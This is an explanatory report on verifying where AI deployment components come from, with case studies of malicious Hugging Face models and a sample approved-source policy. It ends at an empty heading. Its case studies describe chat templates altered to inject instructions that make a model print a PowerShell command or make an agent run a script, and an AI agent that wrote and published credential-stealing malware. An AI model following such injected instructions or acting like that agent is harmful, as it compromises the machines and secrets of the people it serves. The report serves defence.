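# Verifying where models, operating systems and inference software come from in AI deployments

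## What an AI deployment is made of and what provenance can show

Self-hosting a language model means downloading it and running it on one's own machines, instead of sending questions to a company that runs it. This requires many parts, nearly all of them made by other people. The software supply chain is the series of steps that produced those parts and carried them to the machine. Provenance is the record of who made each part, from what, by which process, and how it reached the user. In SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for such records, an artifact is anything that moves along the chain, whether a single file, a folder or a whole system image.

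In July 2026, Hugging Face self-hosted a model to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions of an intruder in its own systems. The company runs a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure, so the attack data stayed there. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that its maker publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does.

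### From the hub to the first answer

Suppose another organisation wants the same model. It starts with the name `zai-org/GLM-5.2`, which gives the publisher's account and then the model. Someone passes this name to a download command, such as the one in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, and gets a folder.

A folder of this kind typically holds the weights, split over several large files, and a small configuration file with the name and dimensions of the network. It also holds a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. Some folders also include custom Python code for a network design that the standard libraries do not support yet.

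To run a model, an inference engine such as vLLM or llama.cpp reads the configuration, sets up the matching network in memory and loads the weights into it. The engine depends on packages, which are libraries that other people wrote. Operators often get the engine and its packages together as a container image, a packed file system that starts the same way on different machines. The container runs on the host's operating system, where a driver passes most of the arithmetic to the graphics processor (GPU). The GPU, main board and network card also have firmware, which is software stored on the devices themselves. Some of it starts before the operating system.

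When somebody types a question, the chat template lays out the conversation as text, and the tokenizer turns that text into numbers. The engine runs the numbers through the weights on the GPU to get a probability for every possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. One answer can depend on up to eleven kinds of component, and a fault in any of them could change the answer or expose the data behind it.

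NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand cyber-security centre's edition of joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, gives a way to classify these components. It divides the AI supply chain into training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, uses only four parts: data, model, application and infrastructure. The six-part version suits a self-hoster better because it has separate categories for hardware and for outside services like the hub. It isn't detailed enough to list tokenizers and container images, so the table places those by what they do.

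| Component | Who usually makes it | Part of the supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The lab that trained the model, or someone who modified its release | Model |
| Configuration | The same lab; people who convert the model often rewrite it | Model |
| Tokenizer | The same lab | Model |
| Chat template | The same lab, or whoever repackaged the model | Model |
| Custom code | The lab or the uploader | Model by where it sits, software by what it does |
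| Inference engine | An open-source project | Software |
| Packages | Many separate maintainers and companies | Software |
| Container image | The engine's project, a GPU maker, a cloud company or the organisation's own staff | Software |
| Operating system | Usually a Linux distributor | Infrastructure |
| GPU driver | The GPU maker | Hardware |
| Firmware | The makers of the GPU, main board and network card | Hardware |

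Training data has no row because the user normally never receives it. It reaches the server only through its effect on the weights.

Quantised copies of models complicate the first row. These copies store the weights in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Many people download them, and the maker is often a volunteer. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google, 2024) treats quantisation as a build, which is a process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts. Compiling a program and training a model are also builds in this sense. On that view, the quantised copy is a new artifact with a new maker, even though it carries the lab's model name.

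Containers have a similar problem because SLSA rates each artifact separately from the artifacts that went into it. A container image can have excellent records even if many of its packages have none.

### Hashes, signatures, attestations and pins

SHA-256, a standard method for computing hashes, turns a file containing only the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalized, the string begins 185f8db3. The method works the same way on hundreds of gigabytes of model weights, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash is therefore a good way to identify a file, but it doesn't show who produced the file, because anyone can compute a hash for any file.

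Suppose Ana made the file and Ben wants to be sure it is hers. Ana signs the hash with a private key that only she holds, and Ben checks the signature with the matching public key. This tells him that the holder of Ana's key vouched for exactly this file. Ana's build server can also sign a statement that it produced the file with hash 2cf24dba… from a specific version of her source code. A signed statement about an artifact is called an attestation. Ben can also pin the file by having his installation script request that exact hash instead of Ana's latest file. The script will then reject any different file that someone puts under the same name.

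If Ben copied the hash from the page that offers the file, anyone who could swap the file could probably have swapped the hash too.

On Hugging Face the usual pin is a commit, the identifier of one fixed state of a model's folder. Without a pin, a request fetches whatever the publisher has uploaded most recently, as Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains. Bandit's *B615*, a rule in a tool that searches Python code for insecure habits, flags downloads that give no version or ask for the branch "main". It also flags downloads that ask for "v1.0.0", which is a tag that someone who controls the repository can move to other files.

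### Four questions that people run together

Someone who reports that they have "verified" a model may have checked whether the file is unchanged, who released it, how it was made, or whether it is safe to use. People can easily mistake a good result on one of these checks for a good result on the next.

According to NCSC-NZ, checksums, hashes and signatures test a file's integrity against its source, but do not cover changes made before publication. SLSA's list of known attacks includes a malicious package that an attacker uploaded under a name similar to Browserify, a real JavaScript tool. Anyone who mistook it for Browserify could have downloaded an exact copy of the attacker's upload, with a matching hash.

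Knowing who released a file does not show how it was made. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders broke into the company's build platform and added malicious behaviour each time the platform built the software. Thousands of companies and the US government then received the altered software as an ordinary update that really did come from SolarWinds.

It is even harder to establish how model weights were made. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe training as often a series of improvised steps across several systems, with no central record and with ways to add new data or code during a run. Practice may have improved since they wrote in 2024, but a lab can still put a valid signature on weights without giving outsiders any record of the training to check.

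A good production record doesn't prove that software is safe either, as an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed on 11 May 2026. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how the attacker proposed a code change from outside the project, and a badly configured workflow ran it with the project's own privileges. That code planted malicious files in a cache, which TanStack's release workflow later loaded. The attacker's code then read a login token from the workflow's memory and published 84 malicious artifacts across 42 packages. Every artifact had a valid attestation with the correct repository, workflow and branch. The malware, a worm, then spread to other publishers' packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

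Security firms and the SLSA project disagree about what failed. StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the packages carried valid attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3, the highest level so far. The SANS Internet Storm Center called it the first documented case of its kind on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The SLSA project answers that npm's built-in records reach only Level 2, and that a platform that met Level 3 would have kept the builds apart and blocked the poisoned cache. The project has its own standard to defend, but its technical point seems right. The distinction would not have helped someone checking a download that week, though, because the malicious package had a valid signature and came from the expected builder and repository. The project also accepts that Level 3 does not ensure that the source code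 was written with good intentions.

Judging whether something is safe to use requires scanning and testing, which can reveal only a limited amount about weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that nobody can read billions of numbers and predict what a model will do. Testers can observe its responses to only a small fraction of possible inputs. Provenance still matters because a test result is useful only if the file on the server is the one that was tested, which a hash can establish.

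### Five ways in, and one without an attacker

The crudest way to get a malicious component onto someone's server is to impersonate a publisher, using an account name one letter different from the real one. A more ambitious attacker takes over the real account or registers a name its owner has given up. In the Codecov attack, for instance, someone used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where users downloaded it directly.

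An attacker can also alter the files at the hub or on their way to the user, without compromising the publisher. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that careless storage permissions could let an insider change a model's weights, and that changing a few of them might have little noticeable effect. The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through a malicious dataset and reached several internal clusters. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, and it checked its own container images and packages and found them clean. These findings are reassuring, but Hugging Face published them within a week of discovering the intrusion, while it was still working out whether customer data was affected.

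An attacker who compromises a build, as happened at SolarWinds and TanStack, inserts the malicious change before the maker signs anything. For models, the target could be the training software or the program that quantises the weights. Finally, the publisher can be the attacker. SLSA's example is SpySheriff, a product that claimed to remove spyware but was itself malicious. Every record can be true when the publisher is malicious, and SLSA states that it does not address producers who set out to do harm.

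A component can also be dangerous even when it is exactly what an honest maker released. Following Russ Cox, an engineer at Google, Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish supply-chain attacks, where someone alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are often unintentional flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a vulnerability in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models. Transformers is supposed to ask for the user's consent before it accepts custom code from a model's folder, but in the affected versions one function asked only after it had downloaded the Python file and written it to disk. A genuine, signed, correctly pinned copy of an affected version would have had the same flaw.

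In that case, a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product, helps the operator find every copy of a flawed component. The search can be slow. Log4j, the Java package that contained the Log4Shell flaw, was nested as many as twelve layers deep in other software.

The table shows how the main checks apply to each route of attack. It assumes the user learned the publisher's real identity and source repository from somewhere other than the download page.

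| Way in | Pinned hash | Expected publisher's signature | Attestation from the expected source and builder | Scanning and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a publisher | No; the pin fixes the impostor's file | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Taking over an account or name | Only for versions pinned before the takeover | Yes, unless the attacker can also sign as the publisher | Yes, unless the account also controls the build | Sometimes |
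| Altering files at the hub or in transit | Yes, if the hash is older than the change | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Compromising a build | Only for versions pinned before the compromise | No | Rarely; the record can be accurate and the build still bad | Sometimes |
| Being the publisher | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| No attacker: a flaw in an authentic component | No | No | No | Often, once the flaw is public |

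Independent parties can also check for a compromised build by rebuilding the same source code on their own machines and comparing the results. SLSA notes that where a build is repeatable, a poisoned original would not match a clean rebuild. This check is realistic for many packages but hardly for a large model's weights, since someone would have to repeat the training at enormous cost, with little chance of getting identical numbers. Quantised copies are an exception because quantising takes far less computation than training. An organisation that doubts a volunteer's copy can download the lab's original weights and quantise them itself.

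## What has come of downloading unvetted models

Attackers used Hugging Face to spread malicious software in several campaigns during 2026. In one campaign they copied an OpenAI release, in another they hid a program inside models that people run on their own computers, and in a third they used an AI agent to write and publish the malicious files. The published download count for the fake OpenAI release reached about 244,000, but such counts are a poor measure of how many people the attackers harmed. Investigators know of no outside victim of the AI agent's files.

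### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face is `openai/privacy-filter`. Soon afterwards someone published `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, with a description copied almost word for word from OpenAI's. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the company found malicious code there on 7 May. By then the repository (Hugging Face's term for a model's folder) was among the most popular on the site.

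The instructions on the page told users to copy the repository and run a script, supposedly to install what the model needed. According to The Hacker News (2026), the script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, a command-line tool in Windows. That command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights, set exceptions in Microsoft's antivirus and installed an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other secrets and sends them to the attacker. The infostealer took browser data, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and saved logins. 田渕 (2026) reported in *「OpenAI公式」だと思ったら…… 24万DLを突破した“人気AIコード”の正体*, for the Japanese site @IT, that the first script also ran a dummy training process to make it look as though the model worked.

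Because the command was on an outside page, the attacker could swap the malware without touching the repository. Pinning the commit and checking every hash would have kept the script from changing, but not the program it downloaded. A safer file format for the weights wouldn't have helped either, because the victims ran the script themselves.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, and many of the accounts behind the likes had names that looked auto-generated. Some of the press still took the count at face value, including Fadilpašić, who wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the criminals had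 reached "more than 240,000 computers". The number of victims could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands, since a person who downloaded the files still had to run the script on Windows to be infected.

Hugging Face disabled the repository. HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with a similar script, all from one account and most of them named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. It also found a connection to a server used in an earlier attack on npm users, and suspects a wider operation against open-source software.

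### Programs hidden behind the weights

GGUF is a file format that stores a model's weights and chat template together. People who run quantised models at home often download a GGUF file and open it with llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama. On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a project called Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published the next day, reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

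The lure in all five was an "uncensored" model, one altered so that it no longer refuses requests. An account called Mir2k published two of them. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, where inference engines never read, so the models answered questions normally. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes the program as a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the computer remotely. It could log keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam, steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets and mine cryptocurrency when the machine was idle. In one of the files the program was compressed, so a scanner that looks for the typical opening bytes of a Windows program would have missed it.

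The hidden trojan couldn't start by itself. Mir2k added a trigger later, on 26 November, by replacing the chat templates of both models. The new templates added an instruction, in French, to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. Anyone who pasted that line into a PowerShell window would unpack and start the trojan. People who had downloaded the models before that day had the trojan but not the trigger, and a copy pinned to the earlier version would have stayed that way.

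Press accounts differ on when the two models were uploaded. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November. ThreatRoundup says that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty placeholders named after models people were expecting. Both accounts could be right if the second file went into an existing repository. In either case, the files were online with harmless templates for at least two days before the change.

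The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model and aimed them at people who work in security. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This could work only if an AI agent with command-line access was using the model. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it would have done.

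Of the 2,428 downloads, 1,946 were of the Mir2k models and 482 of timdedid's. Düzgün's title overstates the harm by calling these "victims". Faisal notes that the counter records downloads rather than people, and that it had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories. Of the people who downloaded the models, the trojan could have infected only those who copied a strange command from a chatbot's answer and ran it on Windows.

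The takedown didn't remove every copy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that Ollama's public library still offered one of timdedid's models on 29 November, with 173 downloads. The SHA-256 hash in Ollama's listing matched the one in Düzgün's report, so Cornelißen could confirm this without downloading the model. Anyone who runs a store of models can also compare hashes to search it for known malicious files.

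### An AI agent that published malware

On 24 November a new account on Hugging Face published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, whose name suggests a modified version of one of Meta's small models. The security company JFrog investigated it, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports its findings. The repository contained a credential-stealing program instead of model weights. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which would run when someone loaded the model with custom code allowed. The attacker had also put the program into two files in pickle, an older format that can run code when a file is opened, and had tried another attack through the chat template. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle files and the template attack by default, so on an up-to-date machine the danger came from allowing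 custom code.

The program targeted servers. It copied environment variables, the settings where operators often keep passwords and keys, and looked for the access token of Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that blocks unfamiliar addresses but lets its servers reach Hugging Face would probably not have stopped the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing those servers to download from Hugging Face but blocking them from writing to it.

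The program first stole data from the attacker's own machine, where it ran 14 seconds after the upload, apparently as a test. It published what it took, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a task list. The data showed that the program's author was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on GPT-5.4. JFrog has high confidence in this attribution but hasn't identified the person who directed the agent.

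Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This repository contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The new version searched for storage folders and database settings resembling those of one particular model-hosting platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found that no data from a real victim had arrived.

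The agent's mistake made this campaign look inept, but an operator who fixes it can easily try again under another name. In one afternoon, the agent went from a clumsy first attempt to a version that triggered no warning.

### Flagged models in public code

Outside researchers exposed these campaigns, and Hugging Face disabled the repositories. Many other models stay online with a public warning. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied what developers do with them. The study started from a database kept by Protect AI, whose scan results Hugging Face shows on its model pages. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models with warnings. Most of the study was a search for these models' exact names in code on GitHub, in records of which models were built from which others, and in Spaces, the applications people host on Hugging Face.

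| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Models that others built on them | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Of the flagged models, 22% appear somewhere in public code. The most mentioned is a tiny test model from Hugging Face, which developers use to check that their software works. The most mentioned model outside testing classifies text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other people have trained 24 models from it, and only four of those have moved to safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code.

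Nguyen and colleagues also examined whether developers check these models before loading them. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out tests, and replaced every flagged name with the same marker. They then turned each file into a graph showing how the name travels through the program, and used an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the graphs. In some programs the name goes straight into a function that downloads or loads the model. In others it passes through a variable or a helper function first, or an "if" statement decides whether the program uses it. None of the recurring patterns contained a hash check or any other provenance check. The "if" statements dealt with practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

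Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ever loaded the model. Their algorithm finds what many projects have in common, so it would also miss a check that only one careful project makes. Some companies may verify models in a separate step that doesn't appear in the application's code.

The paper's figures on unsafe loading also need some caution. They cover 261 places where the developer had switched off a safeguard for pickle files or left it out. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has turned its safeguard on by default, so some of those places would be safe on a current installation.

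I don't see the same problem with the result on provenance, which fits how the tools work. A developer who depends on a flawed package can get an automatic warning from a service such as GitHub's Dependabot. Nguyen and colleagues know of no similar service for a developer whose code refers to a flagged model.

### How rare malicious models are

On the day of Düzgün's scan, Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories. Five malicious ones among them is 0.0022%, or about 1 in 45,000.

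The 16,977 flagged models are about 1 in 120 of the more than two million on Hugging Face, but this rate can't be meaningfully compared with Düzgün's much lower one. Düzgün counted files in which someone had planted a trojan or a hijacking instruction. Protect AI's database also includes models that are in an unsafe format but carry no attack, which explains how a test model from Hugging Face could end up in it. The database covers many formats and was built up over a long time, while Düzgün's figure describes GGUF files on a single day.

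The figure of 1 in 45,000 is also a minimum. It leaves out everything Hugging Face had already removed, including the repositories related to the fake Privacy Filter, five of which had GGUF in their names. It also includes only what Düzgün's scanner can detect. The scanner reads chat templates and looks for extra data after the weights, without running anything. It can't detect harmful behaviour trained into the weights, and it isn't designed to assess scripts that the user starts by hand.

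What an inspection finds also depends on when it is done. Anyone who had read the Mir2k templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with them. Only a check for extra data at the end of the file would have revealed a problem with the models.

Antivirus products and pickle scanners did worse, raising no alarm about the Mir2k files while they were online. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes an older case in which Hugging Face's scanner passed two malicious models that had apparently been on the site for more than eight months. The attacker had used an unusual form of compression and deliberately broken the pickle files partway through. The scanner reported an error at the break and missed the dangerous commands before it, which would still have run. Hugging Face has since improved the scanner, but an attacker can test a new file against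 a public scanner before uploading it.

### Popularity as a sign of trust

People choose among 226,310 GGUF files by searching for a task or a famous name, looking at what is trending, and comparing downloads and likes. Attackers can influence all of these, and those behind the fake Privacy Filter probably inflated its downloads and likes.

Popularity seems to be easy to buy or fake. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* covers another JFrog investigation, from the end of November 2026. Attackers set up at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories that promised cheats for the game Roblox and led to an infostealer. The accounts gave one another about 340,000 GitHub stars, roughly 200 per repository, which would be a good count for many small open-source projects. An account's age is weak evidence too, since most of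 the Hugging Face accounts dated from the year before, although all their pages were new.

Genuine popularity is better evidence, but it shows less than people tend to assume. When thousands of developers have used a model for years, somebody has had time to notice if it crashes or gives bad answers, but it's possible that nobody has looked inside the files. The developers of the 449 repositories that mention the sentiment model may each have added it partly because others had, and the recurring patterns in such code suggest that few of them checked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers may put performance and convenience first or may not know about the risk, and they propose surveys to find out.

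A low download count isn't a useful warning sign either. One of the Mir2k models had only 458 downloads, which looks ordinary for a volunteer's copy of a small model.

### Whether the odds justify the effort

At odds of 1 in 45,000, an organisation that downloaded 50 random GGUF models a year would expect to meet one like these about once in 900 years. If cleaning up afterwards took 20 hours of staff time, that would average 1.6 seconds per download. Reading the publisher's name takes longer than that, so on these assumptions the risk isn't worth worrying about.

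The estimate of 20 hours is too optimistic, though. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter's script to treat the computer as fully compromised and wipe it before logging in to anything from it. They also had to replace every password, SSH key and cloud token stored on it and end their browser sessions, because a stolen session cookie can get an attacker past two-factor authentication. All this assumes that the victim notices the theft before the attacker uses the stolen credentials. A server can hold the keys to a company's databases, and if their theft led to a loss of $500,000, the same odds of 1 in 45,000 would justify spending about $11 on checking each download.

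The odds are also wrong for many downloads. All five models in Düzgün's scan were advertised as uncensored and came from accounts with no known organisation behind them. Suppose that 1 in 500 recent models of that kind were malicious. This rate is invented, but it illustrates how much the value of checking depends on what people download. Avoiding the 20-hour clean-up alone would then justify more than two minutes of checking per model, and avoiding the $500,000 loss would justify spending $1,000 per model. An organisation that puts a model on a hundred machines also needs to check it only once, and a malicious model could compromise all hundred.

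As the objection shows, someone who takes a model from the official account of an established lab would gain little from spending hours searching it for a hidden Windows trojan. Checks that take much less work would have stopped these campaigns. Following the link in OpenAI's own announcement would have led users to the real Privacy Filter, and a rule against models from unknown accounts would have kept out Mir2k, timdedid and the AI agent without anyone opening a file.

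## Writing an approved-source policy

To apply such a rule, an organisation has to decide which accounts count as known and what to do when a team needs a model that only an unknown account offers. It can make these decisions before requests come in by writing an approved-source policy. The examples here concern models, but the same policy can cover inference engines, packages and container images.

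### What the policy has to decide

An organisation needs separate lists of accepted publishers and accepted hubs, since accepting a hub can't mean accepting everything on it. Each publisher's entry should give the exact account name and the page on the publisher's own website that links to that account.

NCSC-NZ recommends file formats that hold only weights and can't execute code, and says these formats rarely have significant downsides, so safetensors is a sensible default. The policy should allow GGUF only with a condition, because Mir2k and timdedid both used its chat template in their attacks. Pickle files and custom Python code should require an exception.

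The policy also has to cover licences, since a model that is free to download may not be free to use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which took part in an investigation of Chinese models, reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A new version of a model can therefore bring terms that the old one lacked, so it makes sense to keep a copy of the licence with each approved version.

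How much evidence to require depends mostly on what the model can access. The same weights can do far more harm in an agent that has a command line and a database password than on an isolated laptop summarising public documents. If both uses need the same heavy review, people with low-risk requests will look for ways around it.

Each risk level also needs a named approver. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that so many parties contribute to an AI system that it is hard to tell who is responsible when something fails. Naming an approver can at least prevent this problem within the organisation. The approver should be someone other than the person who wants the model.

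Approvals should expire because the facts behind them change. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to repeat their assessments over a product's life, and notes that a change in who controls a supplier can affect a model's performance or bias. The policy can set an expiry date and name events that end approval sooner, such as a takeover of the publisher's account. Exceptions also need a written reason and an end date, because a prototype allowed for a fortnight can easily still be running two years later.

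### Publisher, model or exact version

Approving a publisher takes the least work, because one decision about OpenAI or Mistral covers everything the company has released or will release. But it also covers whatever an intruder uploads after taking over the account. A reputable publisher's account can also contain files that nobody meant for production, like the small test model from Hugging Face that ended up in Protect AI's database.

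Approving a model is narrower and lets someone check its licence and whether it suits the task. But a model's name can refer to different files over time. Mir2k replaced the chat templates days after uploading the models, without changing their names. Approval by name also leaves it unclear whether copies are covered. An engineer may honestly believe that approval of GLM-5.2 includes a volunteer's four-bit version.

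An approval of an exact version lists the commit and the hash of every file, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template. Any change, such as Mir2k's new templates, then needs a new decision.

The drawback of reviewing every update is the time it takes. An organisation that runs 20 models, each updated every two months, would spend 60 hours a year on updates alone at half an hour per review. Comparing hashes can shorten many of these reviews. If the hashes show that an update changed only the description page, the weights need no new tests. Slow approval can also delay security fixes, which is a bigger problem for inference engines than for weights.

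Using all three is probably best. Staff can then propose models only from approved publishers. Approving a model settles its licence and purpose, and only an approved exact version can go into production. For the last step, NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of specific versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, with new checks for each new version.

### What the official guidance recommends

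Guidance issued in March 2026 by NCSC-NZ and agencies from seven other countries calls the use of reputable providers a simple and effective way to reduce the risk of poisoned or altered models. It adds that this "does not eliminate all risk" and tells organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted. The two pieces of advice are consistent if a publisher's reputation only qualifies a model for testing. A reputable lab can still lose control of its account or unknowingly train on poisoned data.

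The agencies also recommend asking for a bill of materials for the AI and the ordinary software. They prefer models whose documentation lists the sources of the training data, the safety evaluations and the known limitations. Organisations should test performance at the start and periodically afterwards, and protect the reference data they compare against, since poisoning it would make the comparison worthless. Contracts can include audit rights and limits on the vendor's use of customer data for training.

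Much of this advice assumes a vendor who wants the customer's business. A company that downloads free weights from a hub usually has no contract that could include a right to audit. It can refuse models that lack proper documentation, but it can't make the publisher write any. The guidance also leaves each organisation to choose its own priorities, so it doesn't set risk levels or specify how long an approval should last.

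Pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a downloaded model can disrupt malware hidden in the weights, but often reduces performance. It also changes the model's hash, so nobody can use the hash to verify the modified copy against the publisher's release. An organisation that modifies a model this way has made a new artifact and should record how it did so.

The Coalition for Secure AI asks for much more detailed records, mainly from those who train models. It wants developers to cryptographically record the proportions of their training mixture, such as 80% of the text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums, because someone who quietly changed them could bias the model. It also wants a manifest with the exact version, origin and checksum of each data source. It says developers should sign each checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training, and verify it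 before the next stage begins.

Someone who downloads a finished model rarely receives any of this, so a policy that required it from every publisher would exclude nearly every model. The list is still useful for an organisation that fine-tunes or quantises models itself. It can also serve as a set of questions to ask the supplier of a critical system.

Deployers can also use one of the Coalition's controls by recording which functions the AI framework normally calls during testing, then watching for unusual calls in production. This would detect a summarising model that opens a network connection, but not a planted behaviour that only changes the wording of an answer, because that would produce the usual calls.

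### Rules that bind and rules that advise

Both of these documents are voluntary. In the United States, no general federal law restricts which models private companies may download, and federal rules affect deployers mainly through government purchasing. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to obtain information from vendors about how a language model was built, trained or modified. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the memorandum doesn't prohibit any particular model, and it exempts models that agencies acquire under free, open-source licences. That exemption applies to many of the models that an approved-source policy covers.

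A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, is more demanding. It took effect on 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature", and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause generally doesn't cover a contractor's own back-office use.

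Contractors under the clause have 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data. They have seven calendar days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or the truthfulness of its output, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may be responsible even for a model they don't control. A contractor that runs a pinned version knows when its model changes, while one that sends requests to a supplier's service depends on the supplier to announce changes. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with public comments, so the terms could still change.

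The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs, but these duties don't apply yet. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's heavier duties, which include protecting against poisoned data and models. The EU's NIS2 directive, applied through national laws, already requires many organisations in sectors such as energy and health to manage the security of their supply chains. Those laws cover software in general.

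The UK has no general AI law for deployers. The government's January 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI includes a principle on supply chains, but it is voluntary. Data protection law requires anyone in the UK or the EU who handles personal data to keep it secure, but lets them choose the method. An organisation that wants hash checks or expiry dates therefore has to write them into its own policy.

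### A sample policy

The sample below has three risk levels. Its time limits are starting points for discussion, since the official guidance doesn't give any.

| Decision | Trial | Internal use | Critical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An isolated machine with public or invented data | Company data, with a person reading the output | Customer data, answers to the public, or an agent that can run commands |
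| Publisher | Anyone except accounts with known malware | On the approved list | On the approved list, with a contact for security reports |
| Source | Any hub | The account that the publisher's own website links to | Same as internal use |
| Formats | Any, on a machine that staff wipe afterwards | Safetensors, or GGUF after someone reads the chat template | Same as internal use |
| Licence | Allows evaluation | Legal staff accept the terms for this version | Same as internal use |
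| Evidence | Exact commit and a malware scan | Also: hashes of all files, a valid signature if the publisher signs, and tests on the organisation's own tasks | Also: a bill of materials or similar documentation, and attempts to misuse or hijack the model |
| Approver | Team leader | A security reviewer who didn't make the request | A security reviewer and the person responsible for the data |
| Approval covers | One experiment | One exact version | One exact version |
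| Approval lasts | 30 days | 12 months | 6 months |
| Approval ends early | The machine gets a network connection or real data | The publisher loses control of its account, or someone finds a serious flaw | Same as internal use, or the model gains a new tool or data source |
| Exceptions | None | Up to 90 days; the head of security signs | Up to 30 days; the head of security and an executive sign |

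Every exception should state which requirement it waives, why, and what restriction replaces the missing evidence. For example, Hugging Face needed a model to investigate the intrusion of July 2026, and a company in that position might not yet have GLM-5.2's maker on its approved list. Its head of security could sign an exception for the length of the investigation, on condition that the model runs without internet access.

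The policy makes trials easy to start because engineers need to try many models before they find one worth reviewing, and an experiment on an isolated machine is better than a secret one on a work laptop. A successful trial can turn into everyday use, so the trial's approval ends as soon as the machine receives real data.

Publishing the table doesn't ensure that developers will follow it. The public code that Nguyen and colleagues studied suggests that many would load models without checking them, regardless of instructions on an internal web page. The policy works better if production servers can download only from the organisation's internal registry.

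### Three requests under the policy

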